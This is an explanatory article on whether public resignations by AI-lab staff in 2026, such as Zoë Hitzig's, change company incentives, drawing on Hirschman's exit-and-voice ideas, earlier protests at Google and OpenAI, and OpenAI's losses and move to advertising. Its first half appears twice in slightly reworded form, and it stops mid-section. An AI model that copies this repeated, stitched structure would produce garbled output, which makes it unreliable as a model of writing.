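# Did Zoë Hitzig's and other insider resignations in 2026 change AI companies' incentives?

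## How a public resignation can change a company's incentives, and what earlier ones did

In February 2026 the economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in protest at its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. At least four senior people at the leading AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Their departures raised the question of whether an employee who quits and explains why can change what the company gains or loses by carrying on as before.

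An incentive is what a company gains or loses, in money, staff, customers, legal exposure or political standing, by choosing one course over another. An executive can apologise or promise to listen without making the disputed course any less profitable. A company may also drop a product for reasons unconnected with a resignation, such as poor sales or a rival's better version. And an incentive can change with no visible result if what the company newly stands to lose is too small to change its decision.

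Suppose a new feature will earn a company $500 million a year, and a researcher resigns over it, which costs the company $20 million in delayed work and a higher salary for the replacement. That changes the incentive by $20 million, and the company launches the feature anyway. But if the chief executive sees an even chance that 50 equally valuable colleagues will follow, the expected cost rises by another $500 million and the decision becomes close, although nobody else has left yet. Employees have leverage when they can change a company's decision by imposing such costs or credibly threatening to, and in this example nearly all of their leverage comes from the threat of more resignations.

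### Exit and voice

The usual terms for discussing resignations come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, petitioning or protesting, which he called voice. A customer exits by switching brands, and an employee by resigning. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving before they try voice. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists voice, and Hirschman examined how each affects the other.

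If leaving is easy, people have less reason to stay and fight. The first to leave are also often those who care most about quality and complain most effectively, so an organisation can lose its best critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian state railway, which kept giving poor service even though lorries were taking its freight. Its managers could rely on public money, and the shippers most likely to make trouble had already switched to lorries.

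Using public schools as an example, Levine wrote in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* that when people leave, managers have less work and "the most troublesome individuals depart". Levine added that exit carries no information. An administrator can count the people who leave without learning why they left or what would have kept them.

A resignation explained in a newspaper article combines exit and voice. The article gives the leaver's reasons, but the company still loses a critic in its meetings and someone who could notice if it broke a promise. Even so, Hirschman thought too few of the US officials who opposed the Vietnam War had resigned over it. Colleagues could predict the objections of those who stayed, and therefore discount them. He also pointed out that leaving an organisation whose actions affect everybody is never a complete exit, because the leaver still lives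 with the results. The real choice is therefore whether to speak from inside or outside.

Hirschman's view of the balance between exit and voice changed over the years. In a 1974 article, reprinted as *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), he offered new economic arguments in favour of voice. Later, he found that exit and voice had reinforced each other in the collapse of East Germany in 1989. People who fled undermined the regime's legitimacy and emboldened those who remained. So a resignation can make the remaining staff less or more likely to speak up, and theory alone does not settle which.

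### Five routes from a resignation to a cost

A public resignation can affect a company's incentives most directly by making it harder to keep and recruit scarce staff. Frontier labs, the companies developing the most advanced AI, hire from a small pool, so losing a good researcher hurts them. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. These figures don't show why people moved. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have drawn some of those engineers, but so may its growth and the prospect of valuable shares.

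Prominent researchers were still changing companies a year later. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines, left it for her health and a more focused job, and within days she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI. People like these can clearly work where they want, but that gives them leverage over a particular policy only if they leave a company, or refuse to join it, because of that policy. Evidence that a resignation worked this way would be several further departures or refused job offers in which people named the same grievance, or a concession that managers attributed to trouble with hiring.

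A resignation can also change a company's incentives through its customers, though more slowly. It might persuade subscribers to cancel, businesses to buy from a rival, or advertisers to leave if the product carries ads. Angry posts are poor evidence of this, because people can complain without changing what they buy. Cancellations are better evidence if they start after the resignation and run higher than at competitors over the same weeks. Even then, it would take a survey or similar record to link them to what the departing employee said, because a price rise or a bad product update could cause the same pattern.

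Investors could respond to a resignation by demanding a lower price for the company's shares, attaching conditions to a funding round, or asking for changes on the board. Evidence of this would appear in the terms of a deal or in the risks the company has to disclose to buyers of its shares. A resignation can also have the opposite effect, because an investor who wants revenue may be content to lose someone who objected to a source of it.

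What a former employee knows matters more to regulators and courts than how sympathetic the person is. A former employee can hand over documents or testify under oath, and this should leave a record that is fairly easy to find, such as a subpoena, a complaint or a bill that draws on the evidence. The contracts people sign when they leave therefore matter too, because a former employee who has promised never to criticise the company is much less useful to anyone trying to put pressure on it.

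Finally, a resignation can prompt colleagues who stay to act. They may repeat the leaver's claims with the authority of current employees, as two Anthropic employees did in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, Fortune (2026) reported. They may also sign petitions or refuse work. Evidence of this effect would be current staff citing the resignation as their reason for acting, followed by some response from management. Silence is harder to interpret, because employees who speak up risk retaliation. Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton helped organise a walkout by some 20,000 Google staff in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The following April they accused Google of retaliating against them, according to Fortune (2019).

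### What earlier protests asked for and what they got

Employees of AI companies had tried most of these routes before 2026, with very uneven results.

| Episode | Demand | Who acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon contract and adopt a policy against building warfare technology | More than 4,000 signed a letter; about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract run out and published AI principles |
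| Google, after Timnit Gebru's departure, 2020–21 | Explain her removal and protect research freedom | More than 2,000 staff signed a letter; a few resigned | New personnel procedures; no reinstatement |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | Nearly the whole staff threatened to leave | Altman returned after five days, with a largely new board |
| OpenAI safety exits, 2024 | Put safety ahead of products | Senior researchers, mostly one at a time | A new safety committee; two safety teams dissolved |
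| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Stop silencing former staff | A few former employees, and a press exposé | OpenAI withdrew the terms within days |
| Steven Adler, January 2025 | Candour from the labs about the regulation needed to stop a race | One person | No traceable change |

The best-known success is the protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Google signed its contract in September 2017, and many of its employees found out only in late February 2018. Besides making the two demands, the employees who signed the protest letter warned that the plan would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

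For almost three months they got very little. In mid-May Gizmodo (2018) reported that executives had defended the contract and hosted debates about it, but that a promised ethics policy had still not appeared. By then about a dozen employees were resigning, and their written reasons circulated inside the company in a shared document. One told Gizmodo about realising that "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". Google also maintained that it was only supplying open-source software, which the military could keep using without Google's help, and this weakened the demand to end the contract.

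On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, as Bloomberg reported in Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to prevent a rebellion. The letter had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google kept working on it until it expired. Within days of Greene's announcement, though, Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, which partly met the letter's second demand. Losing a dozen engineers did little harm to a company of Google's size, so the resignations probably mattered mainly because they showed that some of the 4,000 people who signed the letter were willing to leave.

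Staff invoked the new principles almost at once, in another letter that August about a search engine Google was developing for China. They argued that such a project could go ahead even with the principles in place, so employees needed "a seat at the table" (Fortune, 2018). The press had already published details of the project from inside the company. In July 2019 Google told a US Senate committee that it had ended the work.

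Two years later Google took a harder line. In November 2020 a manager demanded that Timnit Gebru, co-lead of the company's Ethical AI group, retract a paper criticising a technology behind some of Google's search results. Her employment ended in early December; she said she was fired, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 the company fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and moved the rest of the group under a different executive. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021), in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*, reported that Samy Bengio, the research manager who had overseen both women, resigned that April. Bengio was the kind of senior scientist a lab finds hard to replace, but in his farewell email he did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute, or ask for anything.

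This is a clear example of Levine's point about exit and information. Colleagues could guess what Bengio thought, but Google did not have to respond to their guesses. At least two engineers had given Gebru's treatment as their reason for leaving, and the open letter supporting her had thousands of signatures from inside and outside the company. Google responded by revising how it handled sensitive departures, but it did not rehire either researcher.

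The OpenAI revolt of November 2023 is the extreme case. After the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, nearly all of the company's employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back five days later, after pressure from employees and investors (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Almost everything favoured the signatories. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they risked little by carrying out the threat. They were asking the board to reverse a single decision, which it could do quickly. They also held shares whose value would have collapsed with the company, so their interests matched the investors'.

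OpenAI's staff were opposing at least some of the people most worried about safety. Nolan said the affair appeared to stem from internal disagreements over AI safety, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was reportedly a driving force behind the dismissal. So in the industry's clearest demonstration of staff leverage, employees supported the chief executive and the value of the company. This is good evidence that an AI lab cannot survive the loss of its staff, but much weaker evidence that staff can make a lab give up money, because nobody asked OpenAI to give up any.

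People who left the next year did ask for something like that. Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised. The company disbanded the team when both leaders resigned in May 2024, less than a year after it began. Sutskever did not publicly criticize OpenAI. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic.

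Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can), left in October, saying "I think I can be more effective externally". Rosie Campbell, another policy researcher, followed. Her reasons included Brundage's departure and the break-up of the AGI Readiness team where they had worked, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

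Hirschman's warning fits this sequence fairly well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had also left, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone. Each exit left fewer people inside to object to the next decision, and in Campbell's case one exit helped to cause another. OpenAI did create a board safety committee in late May, soon after Leike's criticism. It is doubtful that this moved any money or computing power towards safety, since the company dissolved a second team that autumn.

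Yet OpenAI fully reversed one policy during this period. It had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Vox reported the terms in May 2024 and then published the documents, some signed by executives. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and would let them keep their vested shares.

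The wording of a contract is harder to dispute than a complaint about priorities like Leike's. OpenAI could reply to Leike that it took safety very seriously, and nobody outside could check. The contract's wording also created legal exposure and worried every current employee who held shares and expected to leave one day. Something similar seems to have happened at Google two years later. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credited the DeepMind research engineer Sofia Liguori with helping to force a reversal on gagging former staff.

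Adler's exit had none of these features. He had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, left late in 2024 and announced it on 27 January 2025, calling the race towards artificial general intelligence "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He disclosed no document and apparently had no group of colleagues ready to follow. The same day, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors, and Altman said that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases in response. Competition had led OpenAI to do the opposite of what Adler wanted. Adler had written in his announcement that even a lab that wants to be responsible faces others that can cut corners to catch up, which pushes all of them to speed up. If he was right, a resignation that hampers one lab does little to slow the race, because it makes that lab's rivals relatively stronger.

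### Does the pattern hold?

Judging from these cases, companies seem to respond more to a credible threat from many employees, or to the exposure of a specific document, than to one person's general warning. I would not rely heavily on this conclusion.

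## How a public resignation can change a company's incentives, and what earlier ones did

In February 2026 the economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in protest at its decision to put advertising in its chatbot, ChatGPT. At least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three companies that build the most capable AI models, left publicly within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Their departures raised the question of whether an employee who quits and explains why can change what the company gains or loses by carrying on as before.

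An incentive is what a company gains or loses, in money, staff, customers, legal exposure or political standing, by choosing one course over another. A company's statements don't show that its incentives have changed, because an executive can apologise or promise to listen while the disputed course stays as profitable as before. A change in conduct isn't enough to show that a resignation changed them either, because a company may drop a product for unrelated reasons, such as poor sales or a better rival product. An incentive can also change with no visible result, if the new loss is too small to change the company's decision.

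Employees have leverage when they can impose, or credibly threaten, a cost large enough to change the company's decision. Suppose a new feature will earn a company $500 million a year, and a researcher resigns over it, which costs the company $20 million in delayed work and a higher salary for the replacement. That reduces the company's incentive to launch by $20 million, but it launches anyway. Now suppose the chief executive sees an even chance that 50 equally valuable colleagues will follow. The expected cost rises by $500 million, which makes the decision close even though nobody else has left yet. Nearly all of the employees' leverage in this example comes from the threat of further resignations.

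### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* distinguishes two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. Exit is leaving, as when a customer switches brands or an employee resigns. Voice is staying and trying to change the organisation by complaining, petitioning or protesting. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people in place long enough to try voice first. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists voice, but Hirschman studied how the two affect each other. He argued that exit can weaken voice, because the first people to leave may be those who would have pushed hardest for change, which is a problem for anyone who resigns on principle.

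If leaving is easy, people have less reason to stay and press for change. The first to leave are often those who care most about quality and complain most effectively, so an organisation can lose its best critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian state railway, which kept giving poor service even as it lost freight to lorries. The shippers most likely to make trouble had switched to lorries, leaving only the quieter ones to press managers who could rely on public money.

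Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, used public schools to show how exit can benefit managers. When people leave, the workload shrinks and "the most troublesome individuals depart". Levine added that an administrator can count the people who leave without learning why they left or what would have kept them.

A resignation explained in a newspaper article is both exit and voice, in Hirschman's terms. It tells the company why the person left, but it also removes a critic from the company's meetings and someone placed to notice if it breaks a promise. Hirschman nonetheless thought that too few of the US officials who opposed the Vietnam War had resigned over it. Those who stayed became in-house doubters whose objections everyone could predict and therefore discount. He also pointed out that people never completely exit an organisation whose actions affect everybody,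 because they still live with the results after leaving. Their choice is therefore whether to speak from inside or outside.

Hirschman's view of the balance between exit and voice changed over time. In a 1974 article, which a health-policy journal later reprinted as *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), he offered new economic arguments in favour of voice. He later found that exit and voice had reinforced each other in the collapse of East Germany in 1989, when people who fled the country undermined the regime's legitimacy and emboldened those who stayed. So a resignation can make the remaining staff either less or more likely to speak up, and theory alone does not settle which.

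### Five routes from a resignation to a cost

A public resignation can change a company's incentives most directly by making it harder to hire and keep scarce staff. Frontier labs, the companies at the leading edge of AI, hire from a small pool, and a good researcher is hard to replace. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to make the opposite move, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. The figures don't show why engineers moved. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have drawn some of them, but so may its growth and the prospect of valuable shares.

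The hiring market was no calmer a year later. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the startup she co-founded, for her health and a more focused job, and within days she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI. People like these can work where they want, but that gives them leverage over a particular policy only if they leave a company, or refuse to join it, because of that policy. Evidence that a resignation worked this way would be a series of further departures or refused job offers in which people named the same grievance, or a concession that managers attributed to trouble with hiring.

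A resignation can also change a company's incentives through its customers, though more slowly. It might persuade subscribers to cancel, businesses to buy from a rival, or advertisers to leave if the product carries ads. Angry posts are poor evidence of this because posting takes little effort. Cancellations are better evidence if they start after the resignation and run higher than at competitors over the same weeks. But a price rise or a bad product update could cause the same pattern, so connecting the cancellations to what the former employee said still takes a survey or similar record.

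Investors could respond to a resignation by demanding a lower price for the company's shares, attaching conditions to a funding round, or asking for changes on the board. Evidence of this would appear in the terms of a deal or in the risks a company must disclose to buyers of its shares. A resignation could also have the opposite effect, because an investor who wants revenue may be content to see someone who objected to a source of it leave.

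Regulators and courts care more about what a former employee knows than about how sympathetic they are. A former employee can hand over documents or testify under oath. If one does, it should be fairly easy to find a subpoena, complaint or bill that draws on their evidence. The contracts people sign when they leave also matter, because a former employee who has promised never to criticise the company is much less useful to anyone trying to put pressure on it.

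Finally, a resignation may prompt colleagues who stay to act. They may repeat the leaver's claims with the authority of current employees, as two Anthropic employees did in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, Fortune (2026) reported. They may also sign petitions or refuse work. The evidence for this effect would be current staff citing the resignation as their reason for acting, and management then responding. Silence is harder to interpret, because staff who speak up risk retaliation. Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton helped organise a walkout by some 20,000 Google staff in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The following April they accused Google of retaliating against them, according to Fortune (2019).

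### What earlier protests asked for and what they got

Employees of AI companies had tried most of these routes before 2026, with very uneven results.

| Episode | Demand | Who acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon contract and adopt a policy against building warfare technology | More than 4,000 signed a letter; about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract run out and published AI principles |
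| Google, after Timnit Gebru's departure, 2020–21 | Explain her removal and protect research freedom | More than 2,000 staff signed a letter; a few resigned | New personnel procedures; no reinstatement |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | Nearly the whole staff threatened to leave | Altman returned after five days, with a largely new board |
| OpenAI safety exits, 2024 | Put safety ahead of products | Senior researchers, mostly one at a time | A new safety committee; two safety teams dissolved |
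| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Stop silencing former staff | A few former employees, and a press exposé | OpenAI withdrew the terms within days |
| Steven Adler, January 2025 | Candour from the labs about the regulation needed to stop a race | One person | No traceable change |

The best-known success is the Google employees' protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Google signed its contract in September 2017, and many of its employees found out only in late February 2018. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* quotes part of their letter, which made two demands and warned that the plan would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent".

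For almost three months they got very little. In mid-May Gizmodo (2018) reported that executives had defended the contract and hosted debates about it, but that a promised ethics policy had still not appeared. By then about a dozen employees were resigning, and a shared document with their written reasons was circulating inside the company. One told Gizmodo they had realised that "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". The demand to end the contract was also weakened because Google maintained that it was only supplying open-source software, which the military could keep using without Google's help.

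Then, on 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, wrote that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. The letter had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google worked on it until it expired. Within days of Greene's announcement, though, Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, which partly met the letter's second demand. A dozen engineers were no great loss to a company of Google's size, so their resignations probably mattered mainly as proof that some of the 4,000 signatories were willing to leave.

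The staff used the new principles almost at once, in another letter that August about a search engine Google was developing for China. They argued that the principles alone were not enough and that employees needed "a seat at the table" (Fortune, 2018). The press had already published details of the project from inside the company. In July 2019 Google told a US Senate committee that it had ended the project.

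Google took a harder line with Gebru, co-lead of its Ethical AI group. In November 2020 a manager demanded that she retract a paper criticising a technology behind some of Google's search results. By early December she was no longer at Google. She said she had been fired, while Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 the company fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and moved the rest of the group under a different executive. Samy Bengio, the research manager to whom both women had reported, resigned that April (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*). Bengio was the kind of senior scientist whom a lab finds hard to replace, but he made no requests in his farewell email and did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute.

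This illustrates Levine's point about exit and information. Colleagues could guess what Bengio thought, but Google did not have to respond to their guesses. At least two engineers had said they left because of how Google treated Gebru, and thousands of people inside and outside the company had signed the open letter supporting her. Google responded by revising how it handled sensitive departures, but it did not rehire either researcher.

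The OpenAI revolt of November 2023 is the extreme case. After the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, nearly all of the company's employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that he was back five days later, after pressure from employees and investors. Almost everything favoured the signatories. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they would have risked little by leaving. Their demand concerned a single decision, which the board could quickly reverse. Many employees also held shares whose value depended on the company staying intact, so their interests aligned with those of the investors.

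The OpenAI staff opposed at least some of the people most worried about safety. Nolan said the affair appeared to stem from internal disagreements over AI safety, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was reportedly a driving force behind the dismissal. So the industry's clearest demonstration of staff leverage was in favour of the chief executive and the value of the company. It is good evidence that an AI lab cannot survive the loss of its staff, but much weaker evidence that staff can make a lab give up money, because nobody asked OpenAI to do that.

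Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised, according to Fortune (2024). It disbanded the team, then less than a year old, when both leaders resigned in May 2024. Sutskever did not criticize the company publicly. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and went to Anthropic.

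Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can), left in October, saying "I think I can be more effective externally". Rosie Campbell, another policy researcher, followed, for reasons that included Brundage's departure and the break-up of the AGI Readiness team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

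This sequence fits Hirschman's warning rather well. Nolan noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had also left OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who once worked there on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone. Each exit left fewer people inside to object to the next decision, and in Campbell's case one exit helped cause another. OpenAI created a board safety committee in late May, soon after Leike's criticism. It is doubtful that this moved any money or computing power towards safety, given that the company dissolved a second team that autumn.

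But OpenAI did back down completely on one issue. It had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Vox reported the terms in May 2024 and then published the paperwork, some of it signed by executives. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and that they could keep their vested shares.

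The wording of a contract was harder to dispute than Leike's complaint about priorities, which OpenAI could answer by saying it took safety very seriously, a claim nobody outside could check. The wording also created legal exposure and worried every current employee who held shares and expected to leave one day. Google made a comparable retreat two years later. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credited the DeepMind research engineer Sofia Liguori with helping to force a reversal on gagging former staff.

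Adler's exit had none of these features. He had worked at OpenAI for four years, most recently leading safety research. He left late in 2024 and announced it on 27 January 2025, calling the race towards artificial general intelligence "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He disclosed no document and had no visible group of colleagues ready to follow. The same day, investors were alarmed by a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Altman responded to this competition by saying that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases, the opposite of what Adler wanted. Adler had described this problem in his announcement, arguing that even if one lab wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes all of them to speed up. If he was right, a resignation that hurts one lab does little to slow the race, because it makes that lab's rivals relatively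 stronger.

### Does the pattern hold?

In these cases, a credible mass threat or the exposure of a specific document moved a company more than one person's general warning did. But the comparison overstates the effect of threats and documents, because some demands required companies to give up much more than others. Letting former staff criticize the company cost OpenAI almost no revenue, and its investors already wanted Altman back. Leike and Adler were asking companies to put caution ahead of their main product. Even if Adler had come with a leaked memo and 50 colleagues, his demand would have required the company to give up just as much.

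The number of employees who sign a protest doesn't explain much by itself either. Alphabet, Google's parent, had about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018, so the Maven signatories were just under 5% of its staff. In May 2024 about 5% of DeepMind's staff signed a letter against military contracts, according to Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*, and their skills were, if anything, scarcer than those of the Maven signatories. Yet nine months later Google deleted from its principles the vow not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as AFP reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

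Other large petitions also failed. In June 2020 more than 1,600 Google employees asked the company to stop selling to police forces (Fortune, 2020), but Google replied that its general cloud products would stay available to them. The Gebru affair doesn't fit the pattern well either, since it centred on a specific document and thousands of people signed a letter. None of these petitions came with visible signs that many employees were ready to leave. The 2018 walkout didn't either, yet within a week Google had stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration, perhaps because 20,000 people walking out of their offices on one day was enough of a threat.

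Even the Maven concession did not last. According to The Next Web, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", and supplied AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce on unclassified systems in March 2026. When news leaked that a deal for classified networks was likely, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, Fortune (2026) reported. Google signed the deal on 27 April anyway, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). One explanation is that far fewer employees signed the letter than had signed in 2018. Another is that Google now stood to lose much more in contracts and political goodwill by refusing the Pentagon, so even 4,000 signatures might not have been enough.

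## OpenAI's losses and the decision to sell advertising, 2024 to February 2026

By 2026, refusing the Pentagon had probably become much more expensive for Google, as refusing advertising had for OpenAI. At Harvard in May 2024, Sam Altman called ads a "last resort" as a business model and the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) quoted his reason, that ads "somewhat fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service. (Tubefilter dated the talk to October 2024, but Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper* (2024) covered the visit in May.) According to Search Engine Land, Altman also said that year that he liked people paying for ChatGPT because they "know the answers they're getting are not influenced by advertisers".

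Within months, OpenAI was considering ads, which Altman had called a "last resort". Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, discussed the possibility in December 2024 (eWeek, *OpenAI's CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It 'Last Resort'*, 2024). By spring 2025, the company's internal forecasts included income from free users starting in 2026, according to The Decoder. Altman also began to speak more favorably of ads. He said he loved Instagram ads and that OpenAI could probably make "some cool ad product" that would benefit users, though he didn't yet know what it would be.

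In November 2025 OpenAI expected about 20% of its revenue to come from new products such as shopping and advertising features, according to Sultan (2025), *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports*. It then delayed the ads, declaring a "code red" on 2 December and moving resources to improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, announced the ads on 16 January 2026, and the US test began on 9 February. When people objected in February, advertising had been in OpenAI's financial plans for most of a year.

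### How much OpenAI was losing

A company's loss is its costs minus its revenue, and the costs can include non-cash items such as shares given to staff. Its cash burn is the cash it pays out minus the cash it takes in. Reports on OpenAI often confused the two, and some relied on old forecasts.

The best-known figure, a projected $14 billion loss in 2026, was 15 months old when OpenAI announced the ads. It came from The Information's *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024), published in October 2024. The figure excluded stock-based pay, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* later presented it as news. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) linked it to Altman's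 change of mind about ads without mentioning how old it was.

Better figures come from three leaks. The Wall Street Journal obtained documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in summer 2025, which Smith (2025) summarised in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*. The Information obtained several versions of OpenAI's forecasts, which The Decoder compared in *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The blogger Ed Zitron obtained the audited accounts for 2025, which were published in June 2026 after the Financial Times had verified them (Zitron, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*).

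| Item | Amount | What it measures | Who obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue | $13.07 billion | Revenue earned in the year | Zitron |
| 2025 shortfall, forecast in summer 2025 | $9 billion | Described as a net loss, but probably cash burn | Wall Street Journal, via Smith |
| 2025 cash burn | $8 billion | Cash | The Information, via The Decoder |
| 2025 operating loss | $20.9 billion | Loss | Zitron |
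| 2025 net loss | $38.5 billion | Loss, including charges from OpenAI's restructuring | Zitron |
| 2026 loss, forecast in 2024 | $14 billion | Loss, excluding stock-based pay | The Information, via Weinberg |
| 2026 cash burn, forecast in late 2025 | $17 billion | Cash | The Information, via The Decoder |
| 2026 cash burn, forecast in early 2026 | $25 billion | Cash | The Information, via The Decoder |
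| Cost of training and running models through 2030 | $665 billion | Planned spending | The Information, via The Decoder |
| First year of positive cash flow | 2029 or 2030, later 2030 | Cash | Wall Street Journal, then The Information |

Some reports gave OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $20 billion. That figure was its annualised run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months. It was far above the year's actual revenue because sales had grown quickly.

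The four figures for the 2025 shortfall range from $8 billion to $38.5 billion. The Journal's $9 billion was probably a cash figure, because it equals the cash burn that OpenAI was forecasting at about the same time and is less than half the audited operating loss. Tomolia (2026) explained in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* that OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit to a for-profit company produced a charge of more than $41 billion, which is why the $38.5 billion figure is so large. The charge reflected a change in the estimated value of investors' claims on the company, rather than money OpenAI spent. The operating loss is a better guide to what the business cost to run, and cash burn is a better guide to how soon it would need more money from investors.

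OpenAI would need more cash soon. It ended 2025 with roughly $40 billion according to The Information, or about $25 billion according to its audited accounts. At the rate of spending it forecast in early 2026, that would have lasted 12 to 15 months. Its plans were also getting more expensive. In September 2025, The Information had reported that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion in cash from 2025 through 2029, and the early 2026 forecast roughly doubled that figure. Smith reported that OpenAI had signed up to $1.4 trillion in computing deals over eight years, which would average $175 billion a year, or about 13 times its 2025 revenue.

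### Why free users created pressure

OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every ChatGPT answer, whether or not the user pays. This expense, called inference cost, quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder. In January 2026 ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users, and only about 5% of them paid, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects to Have 220 Million Paid Subscribers by 2030*.

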